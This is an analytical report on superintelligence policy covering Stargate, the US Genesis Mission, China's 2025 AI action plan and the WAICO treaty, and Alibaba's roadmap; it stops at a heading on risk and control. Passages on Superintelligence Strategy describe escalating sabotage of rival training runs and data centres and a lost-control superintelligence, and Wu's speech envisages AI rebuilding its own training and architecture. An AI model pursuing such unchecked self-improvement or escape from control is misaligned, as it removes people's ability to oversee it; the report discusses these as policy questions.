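In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November, Texas gave the Shackelford site a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of nearly 2.6 gigawatts. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants to pause new data-centre permits but says she cannot stop projects that already have them.

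### What Trump ordered in the Genesis Mission

Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (text in the Federal Register), on 24 November 2025. He opened it by saying that America is in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the order is about using AI for science.

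The Energy Secretary runs the mission, and Kratsios, as the president's science adviser, provides general leadership and coordinates other agencies. The Department of Energy suits the mission because it owns the national laboratories, several of which date from the Manhattan Project, and some of the government's most powerful supercomputers.

The order's main product is the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that gives researchers computing power, federal datasets and AI tools. The tools include simulation software, AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research tasks, and foundation models for particular sciences. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. The platform is also meant to connect with laboratories where robots run experiments under AI direction.

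Trump set a series of deadlines for the Energy Secretary:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify federal and industry computing resources |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review laboratories that could run AI-directed experiments |
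| 21 August (270 days) | Seek to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
| 24 November (one year), then annually | Report on progress to the president |

The challenges had to cover areas including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the order. In its launch release, the Department of Energy (2025) set the overall goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, has put the country's research spending at $1 trillion a year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The goal is very ambitious, and progress toward it would be hard to measure because there is no agreed way to count scientific productivity.

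### Genesis after a year

The department published 26 challenges in February 2026. At a summit in Washington on 22 July, officials expanded the list to 33 and announced more than $5 billion in commitments from other agencies. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 20 agencies, while the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) says "more than 15". The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and more than $1.3 billion in the next. One of the new challenges is to design weapons components faster with AI agents.

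The department also showed the platform at the summit, after several delays, in a recorded video that disappointed some of the audience. The platform lets approved researchers sign in once, choose an advanced AI model and start work without a separate purchase, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, said that "we have a platform with a capital 'P' here today." The August target was for the platform to do useful work on one of the challenges, and a recording is not good evidence that it could.

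The first round of funding went to 278 teams, which shared about $250 million. The largest award was $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. In October the Department of Energy announced 12 larger projects worth $159 million, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects. By then the department had to use "Super Intelligence", the president's new name for AI, so *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) promises scientific discoveries with "Super Intelligence". The projects include a computer replica of an experimental fusion device, a database of RNA structures and better ways to extract rare-earth elements, none of which is an attempt to build superintelligence. The fusion project still has "AI-enabled" in its title.

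Funding has become the main constraint on the Genesis Mission. Industry partners have pledged $2.5 billion, largely in computing power and access to models. But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft in November 2026 would cap Genesis-related work at about $468 million across three offices. Gil said the mission was "limited by funding". He also denied reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

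### Do they aim at superintelligence?

Stargate comes close to being a declared bid for superintelligence. OpenAI's stated aim for it is AGI, which falls short of superintelligence. But in *Reflections*, a blog post published about two weeks before the White House launch, Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. He has authority over the company's spending, and the company trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene.

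There is some reason to discount Altman's stated goal of superintelligence, because he needed investors and a grand aim attracts them. OpenAI also uses its data centres to serve paying customers. The share of computing power that OpenAI devotes to research would be better evidence of its intentions than the number of gigawatts it has leased. Even so, OpenAI can fairly be described as bidding for superintelligence, because its chief executive has named that goal and is building what he thinks it requires. Stargate is the infrastructure for both that bid and a very large consumer business.

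Stargate does not establish that the United States is making a bid for superintelligence. Trump described it as infrastructure, and the government put no equity into it. His support does show that OpenAI's ambitions did not put the administration off, which is relevant to whether Washington considers it wrong to try to build superintelligence.

The best evidence that Genesis is a bid for superintelligence is Trump's call in the order for "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" and the plan for agents that automate research. Many people who expect superintelligence think it will come from AI systems that do research on AI. A programme that automates science and helps to design better chips could contribute to superintelligence, whatever its sponsors intend.

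Genesis's budget makes a deliberate bid for superintelligence implausible, though. The first 278 teams received less than 1 per cent of the estimated cost of Stargate's Abilene site. Genesis researchers also get their most advanced models from the companies that make them, through the platform's gateway. If the government were trying to build superintelligence through Genesis, it would be training the most capable models itself, or at least paying someone to do so.

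Genesis does have its own model in development, Genesis-Science-1, which the department and the American company Arcee AI (2026) announced in July 2026. Arcee AI will train it on realistic research tasks, such as modernising old Fortran code, recovering from a failed simulation or deciding which of several conflicting results to trust. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and the model will not have unrestricted access to the department's systems. It is a narrow tool for scientific computing, designed to leave records that other scientists can check.

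### Who would control the results, and who could see them?

OpenAI controls the models that come out of Stargate, but control of the hardware is more divided. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, and Epoch AI expected SoftBank to own the hardware at Milam County and Lordstown and Oracle to own it at the other sites. OpenAI's partners could disrupt its work by withdrawing their equipment, but none of them has a stated right to decide what it builds. The terms the companies announced don't give any public official that right either.

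Control is even more dispersed in Genesis. MeriTalk reports that research teams usually keep ownership of their inventions, while the government gets rights to use them. Arcee AI intends to release Genesis-Science-1 as an open-weight model that anyone could download, including researchers in China. This suggests that the US government is not using Genesis to monopolise a decisive technology.

Neither project is as secret as the Manhattan Project was. Epoch AI tracks Stargate's Abilene site using satellite and drone images, company disclosures and regulatory filings, and can often date a building's opening to within a few weeks, but outsiders can't see what OpenAI runs inside. Genesis publishes its awards and challenges, but Trump's order also provides for classified data, brings in national security sites and requires officials to vet users. The work on weapons components will presumably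 be hard to inspect. The public record can't rule out a classified programme somewhere in the government, but Genesis would be an unlikely cover for one, because its director is working hard to get attention and money from Congress.

Both projects aim for an American lead, and both have foreign partners. Stargate's first funders included a Japanese company and an Abu Dhabi one. The Genesis order asks Kratsios to look for opportunities to collaborate internationally, and the Energy Department agreed a $1 billion partnership with Japan in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*). Outside collaborators must still comply with export controls and security checks, which in practice will make it hard for Chinese institutions to take part. Kratsios does use dominance language, but about scientific research. According to the White House, he has said that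 Genesis will use AI for science "at a scale no one else on the planet can match".

### The Manhattan Project comparison

McKenzie (2025) notes that officials compared Genesis in scale with both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project comparison overstates Genesis's scale. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion (more than $30 billion at today's prices). The army ran it in secret to make one weapon before Germany could, and the government owned the results. Genesis has hundreds of small teams working on dozens of problems, mostly in public. On cost alone, Abilene is much closer to the Manhattan Project.

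Trump's order borrows only the Manhattan Project's urgency and ambition and its connection to the Energy Department's laboratories. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had gone further in November 2024, when it asked Congress to establish and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress created the commission in 2000 for advice on the security implications of economic ties with China, and the commission's recommendations are not binding.

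The commission described AGI as AI at least as capable as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. The last part is close to superintelligence, so the commission was in effect recommending a state bid for superintelligence under the name of AGI.

The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms, and the funding for them. It also wanted the Defense Secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. Genesis does neither. Stargate has the scale the commission envisaged, but its partners raise their own money and answer to their own shareholders.

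The case for the commission's programme is that whoever reaches AGI first could gain a lasting military and economic advantage, and that China might get there first if America leaves development to the market. A state programme could raise more money than private lenders will risk, and Stargate's trouble with financing makes this more plausible. It could also protect its models better against theft. The argument depends heavily on how hard China is trying to reach AGI, so the commission needed evidence of Beijing's own aims. Alibaba has declared that it wants to build superintelligence, but it is a company, and its declaration came ten months after the commission's report.

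### Would a state-run project provoke sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued against an AGI Manhattan Project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time. All three oppose such a project even though they want America to compete hard with China.

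*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the proposal for a US Manhattan Project to build superintelligence assumes rivals will not try to stop it. If the United States came close to building superintelligence and kept control of it, it could disarm or dominate China. If it lost control, the result could kill people everywhere, including in China. Beijing would have reason to stop the project in either case, and Washington would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

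Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could escalate from spying to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then to open attacks on power and cooling systems, and finally to strikes on the data centres. They think the threat already deters an aggressive bid, and that governments could make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, putting data centres far from cities and sharing more about what they are doing.

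This argument's claim about visibility holds up well. A civilian research group can monitor the Abilene site by satellite, so a foreign intelligence service surely can too. The site's gas turbines and cooling equipment also give an attacker plenty of targets outside the computing halls.

The rest is harder to accept. An attacker would need to know that a particular project was approaching superintelligence, and satellite images show the size of a building but not what its chips are doing. A mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers. A late attack might achieve little, because a finished model can be copied quickly to another site. OpenAI also spreads its work over several places and rents capacity from Amazon and Google, which makes a single attack less likely to stop it. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that sabotage does not have to work every time, since fear of it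 may be enough to make governments cautious. That is plausible for governments, but less so for a company that thinks its domestic competitors are about to overtake it.

Their argument also applies beyond state projects. If Beijing feared an American superintelligence, it would have little reason to care whether the Energy Department or OpenAI owned it, particularly after the president had launched Stargate at the White House. Private ownership might make the United States look less committed to a bid, but the resulting system would be no less dangerous to China. Trump's comparison of the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project is unhelpful because it encourages foreign governments to see a weapons race in a programme that mostly funds work on fusion, materials and biology.

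The threat of sabotage is weak evidence that a state considers superintelligence illegitimate. A government could sabotage a rival's project while running its own, and under MAIM, governments are expected to keep competing. An attack would pass the test of attaching a consequence to the objection, but it would pass the other test only if the attacker had also stopped its own laboratories.

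## What did Beijing propose in 2025, and who has joined?

In July 2025, three days after the White House plan was published, China released a 13-point action plan and proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement. Most of the ideas in the proposals were older, as Beijing had argued since 2023 that AI should benefit every country and that people must be able to control it. China's plan sets no limit on how capable an AI system may become, and official accounts of the agreement mention none.

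### The ideas before July 2025

Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade. In it, China asks countries to respect one another's sovereignty, keep AI under human control and reject exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. It also supports United Nations talks on an international institution to govern the technology. The United States had begun restricting sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier, so Beijing's case for common rules included opposition to American export controls from the start.

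The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) promotes AI development that ensures "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The 2025 plan repeats those four words in the same order. The phrase is probably settled policy, since it appears in both documents, but the repetition doesn't clarify what it requires.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions attended, and Li suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) lists WAICO's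 aims: coordinating global efforts, complementing the UN, sharing China's advances, and helping to prevent a few countries or corporations from monopolising AI. The corporations most likely to do that were American, so the last aim criticised the United States without naming it.

ANSI describes the action plan, which the conference released the same day, as practical steps for carrying out the 2023 Initiative. The plan was probably not a reply to Washington's, since the conference is annual and Chinese officials are unlikely to have drafted 13 points in three days.

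### Thirteen points, mostly about development

The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) opens with six principles, followed by 13 points. Under the principles, AI should do good and serve humanity, respect national sovereignty, align with development goals, be safe and controllable, be fair and inclusive, and rest on open cooperation.

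| Point | Subject | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opportunities | Faster digital infrastructure and worldwide adoption of AI |
| 2 | Innovation | Bold experimentation, and fewer "technology barriers" |
| 3 | Industry | AI in manufacturing, farming, health care, education and transport |
| 4 | Infrastructure | Clean power, data centres and a unified standard for computing power |
| 5 | Open ecosystem | Cross-border open-source communities and shared technical documents |
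| 6 | Data | Lawful data flows, and perhaps a global platform for sharing data |
| 7 | Energy | Standards for AI's use of energy and water |
| 8 | Standards | More work through the international standards bodies |
| 9 | Public sector | AI in public services, with regular safety assessments |
| 10 | Safety | Risk assessment, tiered management and testing |
| 11 | United Nations | Carrying out the Global Digital Compact, with the UN as main channel |
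| 12 | Capacity building | Joint laboratories, training and help for developing countries |
| 13 | Participation | Exchanges among companies, researchers and officials |

Despite its title, the Global AI Governance Action Plan is largely a development plan. By a rough count, nine of its 13 points are mainly about building, supplying or using AI, and only points 8, 10, 11 and 13 are mainly about rules and forums. The plan calls on countries to explore "cutting-edge innovations" together and to take AI "to a higher level", with no stated stopping point. The terms AGI and superintelligence don't appear in its English text or in the American plan.

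The plan is also loosely worded, and its 13 points do not bind any company or country. The conference published it, and no government signed it. It addresses "all parties" and assigns no tasks or deadlines, whereas the American plan addresses its recommendations to federal agencies. The Chinese plan uses verbs such as "encourage", "support" and "explore", and never "must" or "shall".

### Public good, controllability and sovereignty

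Three terms in the plan matter most for superintelligence. One is its description of AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". The original Chinese text has the same idea in the same place, according to the translation of Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Economists use "public good" for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep from anyone. An open-weight model comes fairly close because copying it costs almost nothing, but the chips that run it do not, since two users can't have the same chip at the same moment and its owner can refuse access.

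Chinese officials use the term "public good" more loosely, for something a country supplies for everyone's benefit. The idea is generous, and it also suits a country that expects to be a large supplier. But it gives no reason to stop AI development at any particular level. If AI is a public good, more capable AI would seem to be a better one, unless it is dangerous.

The term "controllability" could supply a limit. It appears twice, both times in the preamble, but the plan never defines it. In ordinary English it would mean that people can direct an AI system and stop it. In Chinese technology policy, "secure and controllable" has also described equipment that a foreign supplier can't cut off or tamper with. The first meaning fits better next to a principle about serving humanity. But the principle isn't a rule, because the plan doesn't require anyone to prove control before training a more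 capable system.

The sovereignty principle conflicts with limits imposed from outside. The drafters want each country to develop AI in line with its own conditions, and in point 11 they call for digital rules that respect "national sovereignty and developmental differences". Sovereign states could still agree to ban superintelligence, as they did with biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention, but China would have to consent first, and foreign inspectors would need an invitation.

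Point 11 makes the UN the "main channel" for the work. It refers to the Global Digital Compact, a set of technology commitments that UN members adopted in 2024, and supports a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN global dialogue on governing it. The UN suits Beijing, which has a veto in the Security Council and many friends among the developing countries that make up most of the General Assembly. It is also the only forum where nearly every country has a seat, which is a good reason to use it whoever benefits. The plan doesn't propose the centralised control that Kratsios rejected at the Security Council two months later.

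### Point 10, on safety

Point 10 contains most of the plan's content on dangerous AI. It first says that countries should assess risks in good time and prepare specific ways to prevent or respond to them. The aim is a "widely recognized" safety framework, which implies one that governments with different laws could share.

The next step is to manage AI systems by category and tier, which means sorting them by type and risk and applying stricter rules to the riskier ones. Those rules could include a limit on capability. The European Union's AI Act also sorts uses by risk and bans those in its top tier, such as some kinds of social scoring. The Chinese proposal doesn't define the tiers or specify who would assign systems to them, or whether the highest tier might include systems that nobody should build.

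Point 10 proposes a system for testing and evaluating risks, with countries sharing information about threats and developing emergency responses. These measures would be useful if an AI system caused problems across borders, but there is no duty to report accidents and no office to receive reports.

The next part covers standards for data security and personal information, and closer management of how developers collect training data and how models generate output. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which helps explain why the same point covers both privacy and dangerous models.

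The drafters then turn to technical measures. They want more investment in research, secure development methods, and AI whose workings people can interpret. They also want services to be traceable, so that authorities can find the source of an output when someone misuses AI. Traceability can help catch fraudsters and, in a country with heavy censorship, critics. Point 10 ends with proposals for open platforms for sharing good practice and for international cooperation on safety.

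Beijing was more willing than Washington to discuss safety with everyone, and the word "safety" appears 11 times in the Chinese plan and once in the American one. But the American plan names several catastrophic dangers and proposes measures against them, while the Chinese plan names none. Neither plan would stop a developer from releasing a model that had failed every test.

### How WAICO got from a speech to a treaty

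Xi raised the WAICO proposal himself at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. Fudan University describes this as the first time China's top leader had presented it at a multilateral leaders' summit. Xi wanted members to cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. In February 2026, Russian President Vladimir Putin backed the idea in talks with Xi, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026).

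In June, the Chinese government said at a press conference that it was speeding up the work. CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, repeated the official reasons, which were to support multilateralism and to respond to calls from the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) to close the digital divide. No country formally announced that it would join before the signing in July, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

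The signing took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China and Guterres in the audience. The next day Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. He called WAICO's creation "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres told the same audience it was a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

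### What the agreement sets up

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, from the Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz, also lists among its purposes narrowing the technology gap between countries and working out common approaches to governance, standards and the safe development of AI "exclusively for civilian purposes".

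The civilian clause probably limits the organisation's work, not its members' conduct. Russia was fighting a war with large numbers of drones, and it would be strange if it had given up military AI in a founding charter without anyone remarking on it. Any common approach WAICO develops is therefore unlikely to cover the most dangerous government programmes.

Interfax lists three functions: aligning technical standards, helping different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, gives the same list. 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a Xinhua article, describe three areas of planned work. The first is training and technical help for developing countries. The second is a platform that matches AI suppliers with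 countries that need AI and supports "AI Plus", China's own programme for putting AI into every part of the economy. The third is support for the UN, including the Global Digital Compact.

According to the same article, the agreement covers the organisation's principles, structure, decision-making procedure and membership. Members are to deal with each other as sovereign equals. They may keep cooperating with countries outside WAICO, and joining will not put "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. Members could still decide later that a constraint was necessary, but Chinese officials were clearly reassuring governments that WAICO would not hinder them.

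In these official accounts, WAICO has no power to inspect laboratories, license models or cap a company's computing power. The article's list of the treaty's contents, which is incomplete, has no heading for verification or penalties. The nearest thing to a regulatory power is the work on technical standards, but each government would decide whether to make a standard compulsory by writing it into law or requiring it in a contract. A WAICO member could try to build superintelligence without breaching any rule that Chinese officials have described.

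WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), even though the 2025 plan made the UN the main channel. If Beijing wanted the UN to lead, it could have put its money and staff into the UN's own panel and dialogue. Beijing says WAICO complements them. Guterres's presence in Shanghai makes that easier to believe, and a body of willing countries can usually start work sooner than one with nearly 200 members. But China proposed and hosts WAICO and has by far the largest AI industry of any member, so it will have much more influence there than it would in a UN agency.

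### Who signed

Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists all the first signatories. Supercar Blondie is a car and technology site that doesn't specialize in treaties, but its list has 10 African and 12 Asian countries, matching TNW's counts. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

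| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Middle East | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
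| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, one more than the table shows.

According to The Business Times' *Waico*, the United States did not sign, nor did any other member of the G7 group of rich democracies or any EU country. India, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not among the 37 names either. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, but Thailand isn't in the table. Apart from China, no member has a company close to the leading AI developers, although Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told Interfax that his country is among the few with large language models of their own.

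This membership makes some sense for an organisation that spreads AI, because it includes many of the countries that most need help, but it would be a poor one for limiting AI. Even if WAICO adopted a strict rule on superintelligence, the rule would not apply to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and China would have little reason to accept it alone.

The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Senegal and South Africa, which all elect their governments, so WAICO is not a group of autocracies. These four countries do not want to choose between Washington and Beijing, and the promise that members may work with anyone else seems to have been written for countries like them.

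### Who has ratified

Signing a treaty shows a government's support, but most treaties bind a country only after a further domestic step, such as a vote in its legislature. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 founding members to ratify and that WAICO was still preparing to operate fully.

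Russia followed within two weeks. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti's 18 November report, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. China is the treaty's depositary, which means it keeps the original text and receives such notices.

It is less clear when the treaty itself takes effect. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian business news site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. Either way, WAICO had no track record by late 2026, so any judgement about it has to rest on its design and its founders' promises.

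### What China offered its partners

In his conference speech on 17 July, Xi said China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years for people from developing countries. It would also set up centres for applying AI with regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and install a Chinese weather-warning system called Mazu in 30 countries (Caixin Global has the fullest list of offers). The training offer is modest for the whole developing world, at 1,000 places a year. Mazu may matter more, since storm warnings are useful even to countries with no AI industry.

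He also linked AI to growth, urging countries to "accelerate innovation, and expand real-world applications", according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. He promised that China would improve its laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Supporters of faster development would have found little to object to in the speech.

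The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, issued a cooperation plan with other departments on the same day. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes measures in eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source development and digital skills. The plan encourages countries to build open-source communities together and includes ten case studies of Chinese cooperation abroad. It also emphasises supply, and a planning agency is much more likely to write a programme of AI exports and aid than a set of limits.

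### China's case, and what critics make of it

Beijing's argument starts from inequality. A few companies in two countries make the best AI systems, and poorer countries may end up paying for technology that they depend on but cannot shape. Wang Yi told Pakistan's foreign minister that WAICO would help the Global South to benefit equally and avoid an "intelligence divide", according to 吳's *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, goes further, saying that every country has a right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently, according to *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta* (2026), a Chinese state media report reprinted by the Serbian newspaper Kurir.

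The inequality is real, and Guterres, who has no stake in Chinese exports, made much the same point in Shanghai. He said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI for everyone, and he praised China's open-source models. A minister in Zambia or Laos has clear reasons to sign, since the agreement offers training, perhaps some computing power, and a place in the discussions, and members seem to give up almost nothing in return.

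In July Xi also warned against stretching the concept of national security too far in AI, which The Business Times reads as a rebuke to American policy. According to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026), he criticised export restrictions on advanced chips and said that AI should be an international symphony, not one country's solo effort. The 2025 plan's request to remove "technology barriers" has the same target. American officials would reply that an advanced chip can help an army as easily as a hospital, and that China also restricts technology exports when it suits Beijing. China objects that American controls slow its progress, so here it is asking for more access to powerful AI, not for restraint in building it.

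The critics' main charge, which the Italian newspaper La Verità makes in its headline, is that China wants to set the rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, compares the contest to the Cold War rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and considers being the world's "norms-setter" in AI a considerable prize. The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, argues that WAICO can influence how the world uses AI without having any formal authority. If officials from 38 countries learn AI on Chinese courses, write their standards with Chinese engineers and buy their first systems through a matching service in Shanghai, many of them will keep buying Chinese products.

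Exports are openly part of the purpose. Point 12 of the 2025 plan asks for "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry". Grigorenko expects Russia's membership to help promote Russian products in foreign markets. China has far more to sell and will presumably gain more. TNW reports that an unnamed Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". The word "portrays" suggests that at least one government in the region had doubts.

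A defender of WAICO can argue that the United States is doing the same with its own AI export packages, and that a poor country can bargain better with two suppliers. This argument is fair but limited. A country that signed up with both would be better off than one that depended on either alone. Open-weight models strengthen the argument, because a government that downloads one can keep using it after a quarrel with the supplier.

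The defence is weaker for things a country can't download, such as data centres, spare parts, cloud services and trained engineers, which all tie a customer to a supplier. China's rules on generative AI also put "core socialist values" among their priorities, as ANSI notes. A government that adopts a Chinese model may therefore import some censorship with it, although it can retrain an open-weight model if it has the skills. WAICO could usefully spend money on training local engineers to do that, which would also test whether Beijing means what it says about independence.

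The Business Times reports that Western critics also tend to dismiss WAICO as a show. That criticism fits poorly with the fear that China will write the world's rules, but both could be partly true if WAICO does little about safety and much about trade, as its published functions suggest.

Another objection is that Beijing uses the language of safety without giving anything up. China could answer that rules among 38 countries, without the United States, would be useless against the most advanced systems, which is why it supports the UN and talks with Washington. This is a reasonable defence of WAICO's limits, but it doesn't explain why the 2025 plan has nothing on how capable AI should be allowed to become. Beijing could word the plan as it liked, and the plan bound nobody. China would have given up very little by asking every country to hold back from systems that no one can control, unless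 it wanted to keep that option for its own companies.

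## What does Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence show about China?

Two months after China published its action plan, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was preparing for superintelligence. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, began in online shopping but also sells computing power through Alibaba Cloud and makes Qwen, a family of AI models that developers around the world download and adapt. Wu has invested heavily in this goal, so it is fair to say that Alibaba is pursuing superintelligence, but there is much less evidence that the Chinese government is.

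### The speech of 24 September 2025

Wu was speaking at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has a full English transcript. Wu described AGI as a system with "human-like general cognitive abilities" and said it now appeared inevitable. He saw it as only a beginning, to be followed by superintelligence (ASI) that would improve itself. He expected AGI to free people from 80 per cent of routine work, and ASI to create "super scientists" who would find new medicines and materials, help with the climate and make interstellar travel possible.

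Wu divided the route into three stages. In the first, the "emergence of intelligence", AI learns from humans. The internet had turned nearly all human knowledge into digital text, and models trained on that text learned to hold a conversation and then to reason in several steps. His main example of this progress was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Wu thought the world had already reached the second stage, "autonomous action", in which AI assists humans. A person sets a goal, and an AI agent breaks it into tasks and uses software or machines to carry them out. Wu considered coding the critical skill, because agents that write and test their own programs could in theory handle problems of any complexity.

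In the third stage, "self-iteration", AI surpasses humans. Wu set two conditions for reaching it, one of which is direct access to raw data from the physical world. He argued that AI had improved fastest in mathematics, coding and writing because people created those subjects and recorded them as text, so AI can learn from the original material, while in most other fields it has only people's summaries. He gave the example of a car company that plans next year's model from customer surveys and internal meetings, and said an AI with all the underlying data about the vehicle could design a far better car.

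The other condition is self-learning. Wu expected models to build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data into their training and upgrade their own architecture. He also expected them to adjust themselves after each interaction with the world. After countless cycles, he said, an early form of ASI would emerge.

The car example is weaker than Wu made it sound. Vehicle data can show how people drive and which parts fail, but it may not show what buyers will want next year, which companies run surveys to find out. He also assumed that each round of self-improvement would make the next one possible, but the gains might shrink instead. He gave no date for the third stage and no test for whether AI had reached it.

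Wu's spending plans were more definite. Alibaba had announced in February that it would invest RMB 380 billion (about $53 billion) in AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said more would follow. He expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, and said that investment on this scale would help to "welcome the era of ASI". Wu controls the budget, named superintelligence as the goal and tied the spending to it, so this counts as a declared bid.

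Wu also had a commercial interest in the roadmap. He predicted that large models would replace today's operating systems, with Qwen as the "Android" of the AI era, and that the world might end up with only five or six "Super AI Cloud" platforms. Alibaba intends to be one of them, and it would earn money at every stage of the roadmap by renting out computing power. Investors liked the speech, and Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 9 per cent during the day, to their highest level since October 2021, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025).

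### What Wu said about risk and control

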